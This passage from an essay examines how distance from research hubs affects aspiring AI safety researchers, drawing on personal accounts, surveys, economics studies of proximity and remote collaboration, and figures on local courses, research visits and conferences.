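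Distance was only part of his explanation. He knew less about mathematics and machine learning than most young alignment researchers, and months of self-study funded by Christiano didn't close the gap. Two weeks after announcing that he was leaving, he wrote that his biggest strategic mistake was probably trying to produce results and get hired from the beginning. He wished he had spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. He later added that he had jumped between research areas, so he kept starting from scratch and missed the chance to get to know the researchers in any one area.

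One case can't show how much of this was due to living in Kagoshima, but the gap in his training may have lasted so long because he was isolated. In the comments on his post, Möhn said that from early 2016 he had needed a patient mentor with time for a weekly video call, who would have told him to study for a year or two before attempting research. A mentor in California could have done that. Another commenter suggested working as a machine learning engineer anywhere for a year or two and then applying to a safety team, which required no contacts in the field. Möhn agreed, and couldn't remember why he had dismissed the idea.

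He took a software job instead, but from October 2020 he also coordinated applications for the next AI Safety Camp, which was virtual. Someone in his position a year later would not have needed money for Toronto, but would still have had to cover three months of living expenses.

### How missing feedback harms research

In an office, people often get feedback without asking for it. In *Enabling more feedback*, Lorenz describes colleagues who run into each other at lunch and keep up a casual conversation about an idea or a doubt. Isolated researchers have to ask for feedback by sending a draft, writing a post or arranging a call, which can be intimidating. Each time, they must explain the background before the other person can comment, so the two rarely get far into the problem.

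Mistakes therefore last longer. Suppose that a mistake is equally likely on any day of a three-month project, that all work from then until someone finds it is wasted, and that a colleague would spot it the next time they talked. With weekly conversations, the researcher loses half a week on average. If nobody sees the work until the end, the average loss is about six and a half weeks. A colleague with only a one-in-three chance of spotting the mistake in each weekly conversation would still limit the average loss to about two and a half weeks.

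Beginners are also the least able to find their own mistakes. *Some advice on independent research* notes that independent researchers have to evaluate and correct their own work, a skill most people learn during a doctorate or in a research team. Language can add to the difficulty. *My AI safety independent research engineer path so far* describes its writer's experience as a research engineer who left home in the summer of 2022, after the war between Russia and Ukraine began. The engineer's English was too weak for theoretical study, and taking part in discussions seemed to require reading 200 to 300 words a minute.

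In a survey, 37 people in Australia and New Zealand rated how much various problems held them back, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Just over half of them didn't yet work in AI safety. People on a technical path rated the lack of good feedback 2.5 on average, while those in governance rated it 1.2. The technical group's biggest problem was a lack of mentorship, at 3.3, ahead of the lack of well-paid local jobs, at 2.8. The lack of a local network scored only 2.2. The groups were small, with about 20 technical people and 13 in governance, but the ratings suggest that the technical people mainly lacked mentorship, which they could get over video calls.

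Without advice, it is also hard to know when to drop a project. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, an engineer describes leaving work on testing models because it seemed unlikely to do much good. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-4, and the risks such tests look for suddenly drew worldwide attention. The engineer moved to interpretability, struggled, and decided it was a poor fit, but already had funding to work on it. A better-connected researcher might have known that a much stronger model was coming, and a manager could have moved the engineer to another project without a new grant application.

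Motivation suffers too. Möhn liked software development because he could tell whether a program worked, whereas he always doubted that his research was useful. He thought more feedback would have helped. *t14n's Shortform* describes how t14n gave up after several years of looking for a way to contribute to research or engineering, convinced that no organisation needed the help. But t14n attributed this to a lack of brilliance and a shortage of money for hiring, which can also be problems for people in Berkeley.

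### Becoming known from a distance

A remote researcher can earn the kind of recommendation employers trust most by working with someone senior on a supervised project. For instance, two members of Abram Demski's AI Safety Camp team became co-authors on his paper. According to his *Understanding Trust project update*, he had drafted it in 2024, before the project began, so a stranger can't tell from the author list how much the two contributed. Demski can tell, because he met them every week, and a reference from him would probably help them more than the paper.

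A researcher may need more than one well-known supporter. Möhn had worked for Christiano, whose name would have impressed any fund manager. But when Möhn applied elsewhere, Christiano, the person best placed to recommend him, had just stopped paying him. Remote researchers who rely on one mentor risk the same problem and would do well to get to know a second senior person before they need a reference.

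Remote researchers can also publish papers, but getting the work noticed is harder. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* was written by someone building a network through AI Safety Nigeria, who learned of African projects from readers' comments and concluded that the work existed but the wider field wasn't seeing it. If someone setting up such a network in Nigeria hadn't heard of these projects, a hiring manager in London probably hasn't either.

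It is fairly easy to give a talk online, for instance at a reading group or SPAR's Demo Day, but places at in-person events are scarcer. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, Lim (2026) found the bar for attending FAR.AI's two-day London workshop higher than expected. Lim had entered the field through a fellowship in Cambridge, and someone who has taken only an online course would probably find it harder still to get in.

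Chance meetings are the hardest thing to replace. A researcher in Berkeley told an interviewer in 2023 that an established professional he was chatting with had invited him to an after-hours office party he hadn't known about. He met several prominent alignment researchers there and got ideas that might help his own work. Two founders of a start-up for automating safety research spent much of early 2025 on unsuccessful grant applications. Then a funder who had already heard their pitch came back to them through someone they knew from a coworking space. People remember the useful encounters and forget the many others, so such stories probably make chance meetings seem more useful than they are.

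A newcomer in Bangalore, who finished a career bootcamp in June 2026, compared the field to a lively café district that most people can only talk about online. The newcomer had learned of opportunities through the bootcamp that they would otherwise have missed, but the momentum was hard to keep up afterwards. They suspected that people still shared many opportunities in private conversations, and began testing whether arranged introductions could replace chance ones.

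### Surveys of loneliness and mental health

No published survey seems to compare AI safety researchers at the hubs with those elsewhere on loneliness, mental health or drop-out. The survey in Australia and New Zealand asked how often people had felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing an AI safety career. Of the 36 who answered, 14 (39%) said often or always, and another 12 said sometimes.

Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement website Clearer Thinking, surveyed people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. He told 80,000 Hours that 60 to 110 people had answered each question, most of them aged 25 to 45. Loneliness or isolation affected 32%, while 68% had trouble switching off from work and 60% felt like impostors. Few seemed to have clinical depression or an anxiety disorder, but 45% had considered cutting back or leaving, and 52% said psychological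 difficulties had at least moderately reduced their effectiveness.

The 39% and the 32% don't show that distance makes people lonelier. Greenberg's respondents picked their problems from a list, while the other survey's respondents said how often they felt lonely, and in a group of 36 a seven-point difference could easily be chance. People who had already given up were also unlikely to answer either survey.

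Insecure work may cause as much distress as isolation. One commenter on Greenberg's results compared AI safety to an early academic career, in which people also move between short posts and have to keep applying for new ones. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes failing to get a grant and signing up to deliver food to cover the rent. Someone in that situation may be anxious wherever they live, although the rent would be higher in San Francisco.

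Remote researchers can have many friends but nobody to talk to about their work. *Knowing too much alone* describes people who try to tell others that they are anxious about their work and end up either explaining alignment for 20 minutes or hearing that somebody must have it under control. A commenter who had returned to Philadelphia wrote that people outside the Bay Area get so little understanding from those around them that they are better off not thinking much about AI safety, unless they have a remote job in it. University colleagues haven't always been more receptive, as David Krueger told Transformer that most academics considered alignment "very fringe" until quite recently. A SPAR project announced in *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* may provide better evidence on how working in the field affects relationships with family, partners and friends.

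Some people who leave come back. One commenter on Möhn's post had followed the subject since 1999, gave up on contributing around 2005, and became a software engineer. He returned to alignment in 2017 as an unpaid hobby, by then living in the Bay Area. A survey in 2010 would have correctly counted him as a drop-out, but that count would have been out of date by 2017.

### Alienation inside the hub

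Moving to Berkeley doesn't always end the isolation. The 2023 interviewer formally interviewed fewer than ten people there and talked more casually with about 30, most of them involved in alignment. One young researcher had come to find mentors and collaborators, but he avoided asking basic questions because he thought people would dismiss him as stupid. Another kept half-formed ideas to himself because people tended to criticize them harshly. Both had many experts nearby, but fear kept them from getting the feedback that remote researchers lack.

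Others found it hard to disagree with people they knew. One interviewee had doubts about an investment in Anthropic but didn't mention them to friends at the company, partly because he might apply for a job there. Another struggled to consider whether the effective altruism movement was doing harm, since most of his friends and colleagues belonged to it. A reader of the interviews, who had stayed in Berkeley for up to six weeks at a time, added that at nearly every social event there, more than a quarter of the guests came from the reader's own office. The reader hadn't found this in Boston, Oxford or Washington.

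The interviewer chose some of these accounts because they were surprising, so they don't show how common such feelings are. By the time the accounts were published, the researcher who feared basic questions no longer felt so strongly about it. Another person described his first week in Berkeley as finally coming home, after years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived.

Distance can make independent thinking easier, because it is less risky to disagree with people who aren't also one's friends, landlords and future employers. A reader of Ford's article on the field's insularity added that people who talk only to those who share their assumptions never learn to persuade anyone else. But a researcher who had quit a job to work independently thought it was especially easy to accept the field's assumptions when working alone, and recommended reading its critics. Someone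 in a small town who reads only LessWrong may pick up opinions common in Berkeley without hearing the objections people there raise over lunch.

### Collaborators, weekly calls and public drafts

A regular collaborator can rescue a project that isn't going well. The engineer who was a poor fit for interpretability stopped trying to do the analysis and used his programming skills to speed up his collaborator's research. He later took a job with the UK government's AI task force. Collaborators also help with motivation. The researcher who signed up to deliver food observed that nobody wants to look lazy in front of a partner. Möhn thought he would have done best with someone who knew the mathematics and enjoyed reading papers, while he handled the software and the planning.

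A collaborator can also give a beginner permission to study first. A former employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began full-time technical research in January 2026 with John Wentworth, an established alignment theorist. The newcomer had a solid software background but important gaps elsewhere, much as Möhn did, and spent the first months mostly studying. It is too early to know whether this will work better.

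Weekly calls are easier to arrange. In *Looking for remote writing partners (for AI alignment research)*, Möhn invited one to three other junior researchers to meet weekly by video, with 15 minutes for each person. Two people soon volunteered. In a later notice, Möhn wrote that the two current members explained their research to each other, and that questions helped expose holes in their understanding. But the group began only in October 2019, a few months before his money ran out. Two junior researchers can tell each other when an explanation makes no sense, but they can't reliably judge which projects are worth doing, and a funder won't give much weight to their recommendations.

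Calls led by someone senior don't have this weakness. Demski's weekly meetings continued after his AI Safety Camp project ended, and others could ask to join, so at least some members must have found them worthwhile. Groups without a senior member mostly promise discipline. *Join ASAP (AI Safety Accountability Programme)* offered progress reports on Slack and optional weekly calls, with smaller groups if more than about six people joined, because people feel less accountable in larger groups. *Join my AI Safety Writing Group* planned video calls with an hour of silent writing followed by an hour of feedback. Neither seems to have published results. One person who had spent about three years in places with little or no effective altruism community found that video chats about once a month with the same few people helped most. This person considered online company much worse than meeting in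 person, but far better than nothing.

Public drafts can reach experts whom a remote researcher would otherwise never meet, such as the reader who sent the sparse autoencoder team seven missing references. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* argues that secrecy slows research because secret work gets less feedback. Its author had begun opening some research calls to the public and thought they were going well. Open calls are easier for someone with a reputation, since strangers have a reason to join. A beginner will probably get more from sending a draft to two or three people who work on the same problem, with one specific question for each, and publishing it afterwards.

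Language models can now also provide some criticism. The researcher who recommended reading critics also imagined meetings between an engineer, a scientist, a manager and an outsider with no attachment to the project, sometimes with GPT-4 playing one of them, and found this useful for generating ideas. Newer models can check code and suggest objections at any hour, which would have saved Möhn some time, but they can't vouch for a researcher to a funder or introduce them to anyone.

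## What research on distance and collaboration shows

Möhn's four years in Kagoshima are only one case. Economists have better evidence on the effects of distance in other fields, where they can follow many people whose distance from colleagues changed for reasons that had little to do with ability.

### Feedback among software engineers

Of the kinds of work in these studies, programming is the most like empirical AI safety research. In *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) followed software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024. Before an engineer's code goes live there, colleagues review it and leave written comments. The researchers had 174,014 of these comments, on the work of 1,055 engineers, from August 2019 to December 2020.

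Before the pandemic, some engineering teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. A team's arrangement often depended on whether a new hire could find a free desk near the rest of the team. If sitting together had increased the feedback engineers received, those on the one-building teams should have lost more feedback than the others when the offices closed and everyone worked from home.

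While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 1.92 more comments (23.9% more) on each program, meaning each change to the code. After the closure, the gap shrank to 0.57. When the researchers also allowed for lasting differences between engineers, they found that losing proximity reduced feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program. Comments from people outside the team showed no such change, so it is unlikely that the original gap existed only because teams that sat together had work that needed more review before the pandemic. Comments that a trained classifier rated as useful also fell, by 21–23%.

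Where engineers sit affects even their written comments, which they can send from anywhere. Emanuel and colleagues think people ask for help more readily when they see each other. Engineers who sat with their teams asked 48% more follow-up questions, but only while the offices were open. Engineers whose teammates were just ten minutes away received no more feedback than those whose teammates were in other states.

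Engineers in the same building also gave each other 14.5% less feedback if even one teammate worked in another building. If one person had to join a meeting by video, the whole team usually did, including people at neighbouring desks.

### Who gained and who paid

The engineers with the most to learn lost the most feedback when the offices closed. New employees who had sat with their teams lost about two more comments per program than new employees who hadn't. The difference was about 2.5 comments for young engineers and 3.7 for women, who also asked fewer people for feedback once they were remote. The researchers found no detectable effect for engineers who were neither young nor new to the company.

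The evidence on code quality comes from the return to the office. After the company required three days a week on site, engineers whose teammates were all based at the same office became 2.2 percentage points less likely than those on scattered teams to add files that someone later deleted, and 1.4 points less likely to introduce a serious bug. These are large changes, since about 15% of programs included such files and 3.5% had such bugs. But engineers on scattered teams tended to be older and to do different work, and statistical adjustments may not fully account for these differences. The benefits seem to last, because engineers who had sat with their teams before the pandemic wrote better code even when everyone was at home.

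Teaching reduced experienced engineers' own output. Before the closure, those who sat with their teams wrote 0.76 fewer programs a month for the company's main code than those on teams in two buildings, a large difference given that the average engineer wrote about two. The gap disappeared when the offices closed. Under the three-day rule, engineers on same-office teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs across all the company's code, and experienced engineers accounted for the drop. In that comparison, "experienced" meant more than 16 months at the company, so people can lose time to teaching quite early in their careers.

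While its offices were closed, the company also hired a smaller share of young engineers, with less than a third of new engineers under 29, compared with more than half before the closure and after the reopening. The effect of proximity on pay is less clear. Emanuel and colleagues reported in their 2023 version that proximity held back pay rises at first and increased them later, but the 2026 version finds similar total pay on both types of team.

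The data come from one company, and a sudden move home in a pandemic may disrupt feedback more than planned remote work does. The comments also date from before engineers could ask a language model to review their code. But the data leave out advice that people gave aloud, so sitting together may have helped more than the comments show.

### New ideas on video calls

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested a different part of collaboration, coming up with ideas, in an experiment published in Nature in 2022. According to a summary by Nature Asia, they recruited 1,490 people at five sites of a telecommunications company in Europe, the Middle East and South Asia. They paired people at random, either face to face or by video, and asked each pair to think of new products and choose one to submit. Because the pairing was random, differences in talent are unlikely to explain the results.

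Pairs in the same room produced more ideas, and more creative ones, than pairs on video. The video pairs were no worse at choosing which idea to pursue, and their final ideas were just as good, according to Scientific American. Working by video may therefore do little harm to a team that needs only one good idea, but a research group that keeps a list of ideas for later projects could lose more.

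According to *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation* (Horvát and Uzzi, 2022), Brucks and Levav think a screen limits the information teammates can share. Brucks told Medical Xpress (2022) that people should turn their cameras off while generating ideas, so they can walk and look around. She also told CORDIS that the effect on idea generation probably won't fade as people get used to video calls, because it appeared in a real company as well as in the laboratory.

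The researchers excluded engineers in Poland, who met in a hotel conference room and paid more attention to the coffee and cookies than to the instructions. This was sensible, but they decided it after seeing how people behaved. The experiment also covered one short task, whereas two researchers who talk every week for a year can return to an idea many times. Horvát and Uzzi call the work only a first step towards finding out which ways of communicating are best for creativity.

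### Measuring a breakthrough

*Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022; published in Nature in 2023) studied discoveries rather than ideas, using 20 million journal papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents. It classed a team as on-site if all its members worked in the same city and as remote if they didn't.

Their measure of a breakthrough, the disruption score, depends on whether later researchers still cite the work that a paper built on. Suppose that nᵢ later papers cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ cite both, and nₖ cite only the references. Then

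D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

The score, D, runs from −1 to 1. If 30 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both it and its references, and 60 cite only its references, D is 0.2. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, because later authors cited it instead of the earlier work. The 2001 paper on the human genome scores −0.017. Lin and colleagues counted every paper above zero as disruptive.

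People dispute the measure because papers like the genome paper score badly even though researchers in many fields relied on them. Those researchers also cited the work that came before, which lowers the score. A paper with a short reference list can also score well without being very original, because it gives later authors few earlier works to cite alongside it. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, told Science Media Centre Spain that he wouldn't expect much from counting huge numbers of papers when perhaps 10% at best are worthwhile. He would rather interview scientists and take part in their work, though he also believes face-to-face meetings are vital.

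Supporters of the measure point out that Nobel-winning papers score in the top 2% on average and that review articles score near the bottom. Researchers are still refining the measure, and *When disruption endures* (2025) describes a framework for identifying rare breakthroughs that remain central to later work. Lin and colleagues also tried a measure that doesn't use citations, and found that 0.40% of on-site papers introduced a new scientific concept, compared with 0.32% of remote ones.

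### Whether the remote penalty has disappeared

Lin and colleagues found that 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% for teams whose members were more than 600 kilometres apart on average. Other differences between the teams explain most of this gap. Across all on-site and remote teams, the gap was 4.8 percentage points. It fell to 0.9 points (20.4% for on-site teams and 19.5% for remote ones) after they accounted for field, period, team size, the authors' experience, who the authors were and other factors. Papers by distant teams also received more citations in their first five years, so remote work doesn't seem to make papers less influential by that measure.

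Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), in *Disrupting Science*, used the same database but reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied nearly 13 million teams from 1961 to 2020 and counted only the top 10% of scores as disruptive. Among teams that published together in several years, they compared work from before and after members moved to different institutions. Teams became 0.6 percentage points less likely to produce disruptive work after separating, from a base of about 10%, and the loss grew to more than two points by the fourth year.

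But this average combines periods with different results. The penalty was clear until 2010, statistically undetectable in the 2010s as a whole, and a small advantage after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to tools such as Slack, Zoom and Google Drive. They also found a smaller penalty where broadband was more common, which supports this explanation, though that result was statistically weak.

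Carl Frey worked on both studies, but their press headlines appear to conflict. The University of Oxford announced the first in 2022 as *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely* and the second a year later as *Remote collaborations deliver fewer scientific breakthroughs*.

The results conflict less than the headlines suggest. Lin and colleagues also found that the adjusted penalty shrank, from 1.3 points before 2000 to 0.8 afterwards, and they didn't analyze the years after 2015 separately. The studies also define remote teams differently. Chen and colleagues count a team split between two universities in the same city as remote, while Lin and colleagues count it as on-site. Remote teams' advantage after 2015 is the least certain result, because those papers had had little time to collect citations. Chen and colleagues compared papers from the same field and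 year, but this wouldn't fully correct for the short period if remote teams' papers attract citations faster. The safest reading is that remote teams did have a small disadvantage, which may since have disappeared.

Lin and colleagues' evidence on who does what may be more useful to a junior researcher. They collected statements of each author's contribution to 89,575 papers in four journals. The same scientists helped conceive the research on 63% of their on-site papers but 51% of their remote ones, while their share of experimental work hardly changed. In remote teams, the chance that two authors had both helped conceive the project was 33% if they had equally many citations, but 23% if one had 10,000 times as many as the other. In on-site teams, it was about 34% regardless of the gap in citations. Some of the on-site pairs were probably students and their advisers, so a formal duty to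 teach may explain part of the difference between remote and on-site teams.

### Which universities gained from an early network

These studies mostly compare people who already have collaborators. For people without any, it matters more whether a new way of communicating leads to collaborations. BITNET, an early academic network, let American universities exchange email and files from 1981. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006; journal version 2008) used 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals to examine how 270 universities' collaborations changed as they joined BITNET.

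Once both universities in a pair had joined, they became about 40% more likely to publish together in a given year. For pairs of one top and one middle-ranked university, the increase was 133%. Middle-ranked universities also published more in these journals overall, while those at the top and bottom showed no clear change. The percentages are large partly because such collaborations were rare. Among pairs in which at least one university hadn't joined, fewer than one in a thousand published together in a typical year.

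Universities chose when to join, so early joiners may have been improving anyway. This is less likely because collaboration between two universities didn't rise before they were connected, or when only one of them had joined.

Distance still mattered after universities adopted email. When a top-ranked university was paired with a middle-ranked one, the increase in collaboration was several times larger if the two were close together, like MIT and Northeastern in Boston. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email works best for people who also meet. They checked the backgrounds of researchers in 163 collaborations and found that many had once been at the same institution, usually as professor and student. But a network can also bring new people together. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors connected to universities patented much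 more after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams.

### What carries over to AI safety

None of these researchers studied AI safety, so applying their results to it requires inference. The engineers are the best match because they worked on computers, many were young, and the people able to teach them had other work to do. A junior safety researcher therefore probably learns more sitting beside a good team than working for it from home. The inference is much weaker for an experienced researcher, since engineers who were neither young nor new had no detectable loss of feedback.

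But most remote beginners can't choose between working in Redwood Research's office and doing the same job from home. Without a remote project, they might be studying alone, and the engineering study included no one in that position. The BITNET evidence is a better guide for them. By analogy, online programmes should help most when they connect newcomers with established researchers, and people with some training and equipment may benefit more than those with neither. The second inference is less certain, because a low-ranked university in 1985 is not much like a talented programmer in Lagos today.

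Scheduled supervision might recover some of the lost feedback. The retailer's engineers had to ask for comments from busy colleagues, who got no reward for writing long ones. A SPAR mentor has agreed in advance to give mentees time every week. With a fixed weekly call, a shy beginner at least doesn't have to ask for feedback, but no study here tested whether this makes up for distance.

Bringing juniors into an office also wouldn't end the shortage of supervisors. If experienced safety researchers lost the same 11.7% of their output as the engineers, they would lose the equivalent of nearly five hours of a 40-hour week, about as much as many SPAR mentors might spend on mentoring anyway. This comparison is rough, because the engineers' output was measured in programs rather than hours and the figure is an average for whole teams. Still, an organisation that brings juniors on site should expect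 its senior staff to finish less of their own research.

The effect of one distant teammate suggests that when an office-based team hires one remote person, the people still in the office may give each other less feedback. That would give employers another reason to want everyone on site. A team that is remote from the start doesn't have this in-person feedback to lose. A mixed team could probably limit the loss by holding some meetings in person and giving the remote member a separate call, though that member would then miss part of the discussion.

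Remote juniors may also get too little practice in choosing research questions. SPAR mentors usually propose the projects, and the contribution statements suggest that distance makes junior and senior researchers less likely to develop ideas together. If the pattern holds in AI safety, mentors could help by asking each mentee to propose the next experiment before suggesting one themselves. The video experiment gives some reason to think that the pair could then choose between their proposals as well on a call as in person.

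The results on breakthroughs apply least to AI safety. Lin and colleagues left out conference papers, which include much of the best work in machine learning, and a database of journal articles also excludes forum posts like the one that introduced the logit lens. Even if the 0.9-point penalty applied to AI safety, it would be a poor reason to turn down a distant collaborator who had a skill that nobody nearby could offer.

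## Local cohorts, shared offices and short visits

Someone who can't work in a team's office may still be able to spend Saturdays with other learners in their own city, or a few weeks with researchers at a hub, both of which cost far less than moving.

### Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a free part-time course for people in the Asia-Pacific region who can program but can't leave a job or family to study overseas. Its first round began in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025 and lasted 14 weeks. Participants met every Saturday from 9:30 to 5:00 and worked in pairs, with a new partner each week. They used material from ARENA, a full-time course in machine learning for safety research. The teaching assistant worked remotely, which was sensible because many cities with a dozen keen programmers have no expert available to teach them.

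The organisers chose 21 of 46 applicants and asked each for a bond of A$150. Anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 in-person sessions and finished a project got A$165 back. Nineteen people completed the course. On average, they put their chance of getting through the ARENA material alone at 42%, and nine put it at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just finished the course with help, but they are consistent with the difficulty 80,000 Hours' advisees have studying alone.

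Some participants felt that being paired with someone with very different skills slowed them down. At about one ARENA day a week, the whole curriculum would have taken 25 weeks, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards), which several participants had wanted.

TARA's first round cost A$18,880, or A$899 (roughly US$580) per participant. Volunteers did much of the organising and both venues were free. In *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, one organiser estimates that TARA's format is normally 5 to 15 times cheaper than an in-person fellowship, and warns that the first round may have been over 20 times cheaper only because of these savings.

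TARA has since grown to about 75 accepted participants in six cities for the first round of 2026, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. *Announcing TARA* said each remote assistant would look after about 26 people in two cities. For the second round, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* advertised these jobs at A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week. On these figures, teaching alone would cost about A$560 per participant over 14 weeks.

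Six months after TARA's first round, 29% of participants had won places on further fellowships, such as SPAR, and 29% had moved into AI safety roles. The organisers don't say how many people they counted or whether the two groups overlap. They later reported that 9 of the 15 graduates they tracked (60%) had a fellowship or a role within a year. If none of the other six people who started did, the share falls to 43%. SPAR is further training, and at least three of the early roles were part-time, so fewer than nine people may have had lasting research jobs. TARA has no comparison group, though the 25 rejected applicants would be a natural one.

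### Completion rates in Australia and Germany

AIS Collab Germany ran an eight-week introduction to AI safety with weekly discussions and two or three hours of reading. It recruited in one country, but most of its groups met online. The first round had about ten online groups and two to four in-person groups, and the second had eight online and one in person. The organisers didn't report completions separately for the in-person groups, so completion rates can't be compared between the two formats.

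| | TARA, 2025 | Germany, winter 2023 | Germany, summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 46 | 118 | 83 |
| Took part | 21 | 63 | 60 |
| Finished | 19 | 30 | 38 |
| Finished, as a share of those who took part | 90% | 48% | 63% |
| Finished, as a share of applicants | 41% | 25% | 46% |

About half of the German participants stayed engaged throughout. Weekly attendance fell from about 90% to 40% in the first round. In the second it fell from 78% to 38%, then recovered to 48%. Only 18 people answered the first survey, and about half of them said they wouldn't have engaged with AI safety without the course. Only eight answered the second, and about two of them said the same.

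A course can raise its completion rate by admitting fewer applicants. TARA's 90% is much higher than either German figure, but it excludes the more than half of applicants whom TARA turned away. The German organisers accepted 82 of 83 people in the second round, and those with little commitment dropped out on their own. As a share of applicants, slightly more people completed the second German round than completed TARA.

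TARA's length should have lowered its completion rate, since 14 full Saturdays offer many more chances to give up than eight discussions. The bond probably raised the rate, because a deposit discourages half-hearted people from taking a place and gives those who start a reason to finish. But a higher completion rate doesn't show that anyone learned more. To measure the bond's effect, TARA could ask a random half of its participants to pay one, though it would need several rounds to detect anything but a large difference.

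Courses also define completion differently. TARA required a project from everyone, while the German course made projects optional and received fewer than five in the first round and two in the second. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, gives certificates for courses based on its textbook only to people who attend 80% of sessions and submit a project or equivalent. A TARA participant who attended 10 of 14 sessions (71%) would not meet CeSIA's attendance requirement.

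AI Safety Collab, the international version of the German course, had 236 active participants in spring 2025. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer* advertised a completion rate of 63%, and *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) advertised 54%. The winter course had only four weeks of discussions after an orientation week. If more people finish it, the shorter length may be the reason.

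### Shared offices and research visits

Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) are the field's best-known shared offices, and Kyriacos launched Australia's first such office before running TARA. A desk in one gives an independent researcher daily company and people to ask questions. Nobody seems to have published figures on whether it also leads to better research or a job. People in a shared office have no duty to review each other's work, unlike the software engineers' teammates in the study by Emanuel and colleagues, so a newcomer would do well to arrange a regular exchange of drafts with one or two neighbours.

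Short residencies also include teaching or a project. The full-time version of ARENA brought 29 people to LISA for five weeks in January and February 2026, and they rated their enjoyment 9.7 out of 10 on average, according to the *ARENA 7.0 Impact Report*. TARA's participants were about as enthusiastic and kept their jobs, but they covered less of the curriculum. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship ran for ten weeks in early 2026, seven of them in person, and people from elsewhere in Australia could take part without a visa or a long stay abroad.

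A research visit is usually less structured. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes a two-week stay by a researcher with a background in statistical physics. The center works inside Constellation, where the visitor could count on three free meals a day and sat at different tables to meet as many people as possible. The visitor had been told that the building housed 15 to 20 safety organisations and hadn't realised that many existed.

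The visitor had stopped following technical safety research closely after 2022 and knew ARC mainly for its work on eliciting latent knowledge. ARC had since turned to a different question, which was how to show that a model will almost never do something catastrophic. Testing a model on many inputs might show that it fails at most once in a million. That isn't enough for a system that billions of people will use for years, and nobody could run enough tests to establish a rate of 10⁻³⁰. ARC therefore wants to understand a model's workings at least as well as testing would allow. If researchers could show that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, then its overall probability would be below

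10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ × 10⁻¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

The visitor could have learned all this at home from a public post by ARC's Eric Neyman. The rest of the visit would have been much harder to get online. ARC's researchers chose small problems that suited a physicist, and people there spent their days arguing over such problems at a whiteboard. Both sides could see whether they worked well together.

The invitation came from Mike Winer, a physicist affiliated with ARC, whom the visitor had met at a workshop in New York. They had contacts in common. When Winer later gave a talk at Yale, the visitor took him out for pizza and received the invitation by the end of the evening. Someone at a university that such speakers never visit would have had little chance of being invited this way.

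People with a background in computer science, mathematics or theoretical physics can also apply to ARC without knowing anyone there. ARC usually hires people by having them spend ten weeks as visiting researchers, then offering a full-time post if both sides are happy. Ten weeks is long enough to judge somebody's research, but TARA's participants couldn't manage that kind of absence.

### Conferences in person and online

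The best figures on conferences come from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA Global and supports EAGx events organised by local teams. The conferences cover all of effective altruism, including AI safety. CEA asks attendees how likely they are to recommend the event, on a scale from 0 to 10, and how many connections they made, meaning people they would now feel comfortable asking for a favour.

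| Event | Organisers' cost per attendee | New connections per attendee | Recommendation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Global London 2021, in person | not given | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| EA Global London 2021, online | not given | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| EAGx, late 2022, in person | about $880 | 7.8 | not given |
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | $50–80 | 3.7 | not given |
| EA Global 2024 | about $1,300 | about 9.4 | 8.8 |
| EAGx 2024, in person | about $580 | about 9 | 8.9 |
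| EAGxAmsterdam 2025 | €387 | 10 | 8.9 |

The 2024 figures come from *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team* and are net of what attendees paid. The Amsterdam figures come from Herbert's post *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* (2026) and the discussion below it.

At a hybrid conference in London in 2021, people made four times as many connections in person as online. A CEA organiser gave this figure in reply to *More virtual/hybrid EAG(x) participation options* by Eevee (2025), who had missed a conference and wanted an online ticket. The organiser explained that people at the venue were too busy with each other to talk to anyone online. Neel Nanda also thought a fully virtual event would be much more valuable than a hybrid one. In 2022, when everyone at the virtual event was online, the ratio was only about two to one, which supports his view.

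Few people may want to attend a hybrid conference online. *One Attempt at Building an Inclusive & Accessible Hybrid Astronomy Conference* (2026) mentions that the American Astronomical Society moved away from the format after holding three fully hybrid meetings, because less than 2% of participation was online. Other astronomers have found that hybrid meetings can work on small budgets and make conferences much more accessible.

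Virtual conferences give funders more connections for their money. EAGxVirtual cost $50–80 per person, or $14–22 per connection, compared with about $113 per connection at the in-person EAGx events. But a researcher with one free weekend gets about twice as much from attending in person. CEA also scored the concrete results that attendees reported months later, giving 20 points for a job, internship or full-time grant and 5 for meeting a future collaborator. Virtual attendees averaged 0.4 points and in-person attendees 1.1. One staff member did the scoring, and the three highest-scoring stories at each event accounted for 20–55% of the total, so most people achieved much less than the average suggests.

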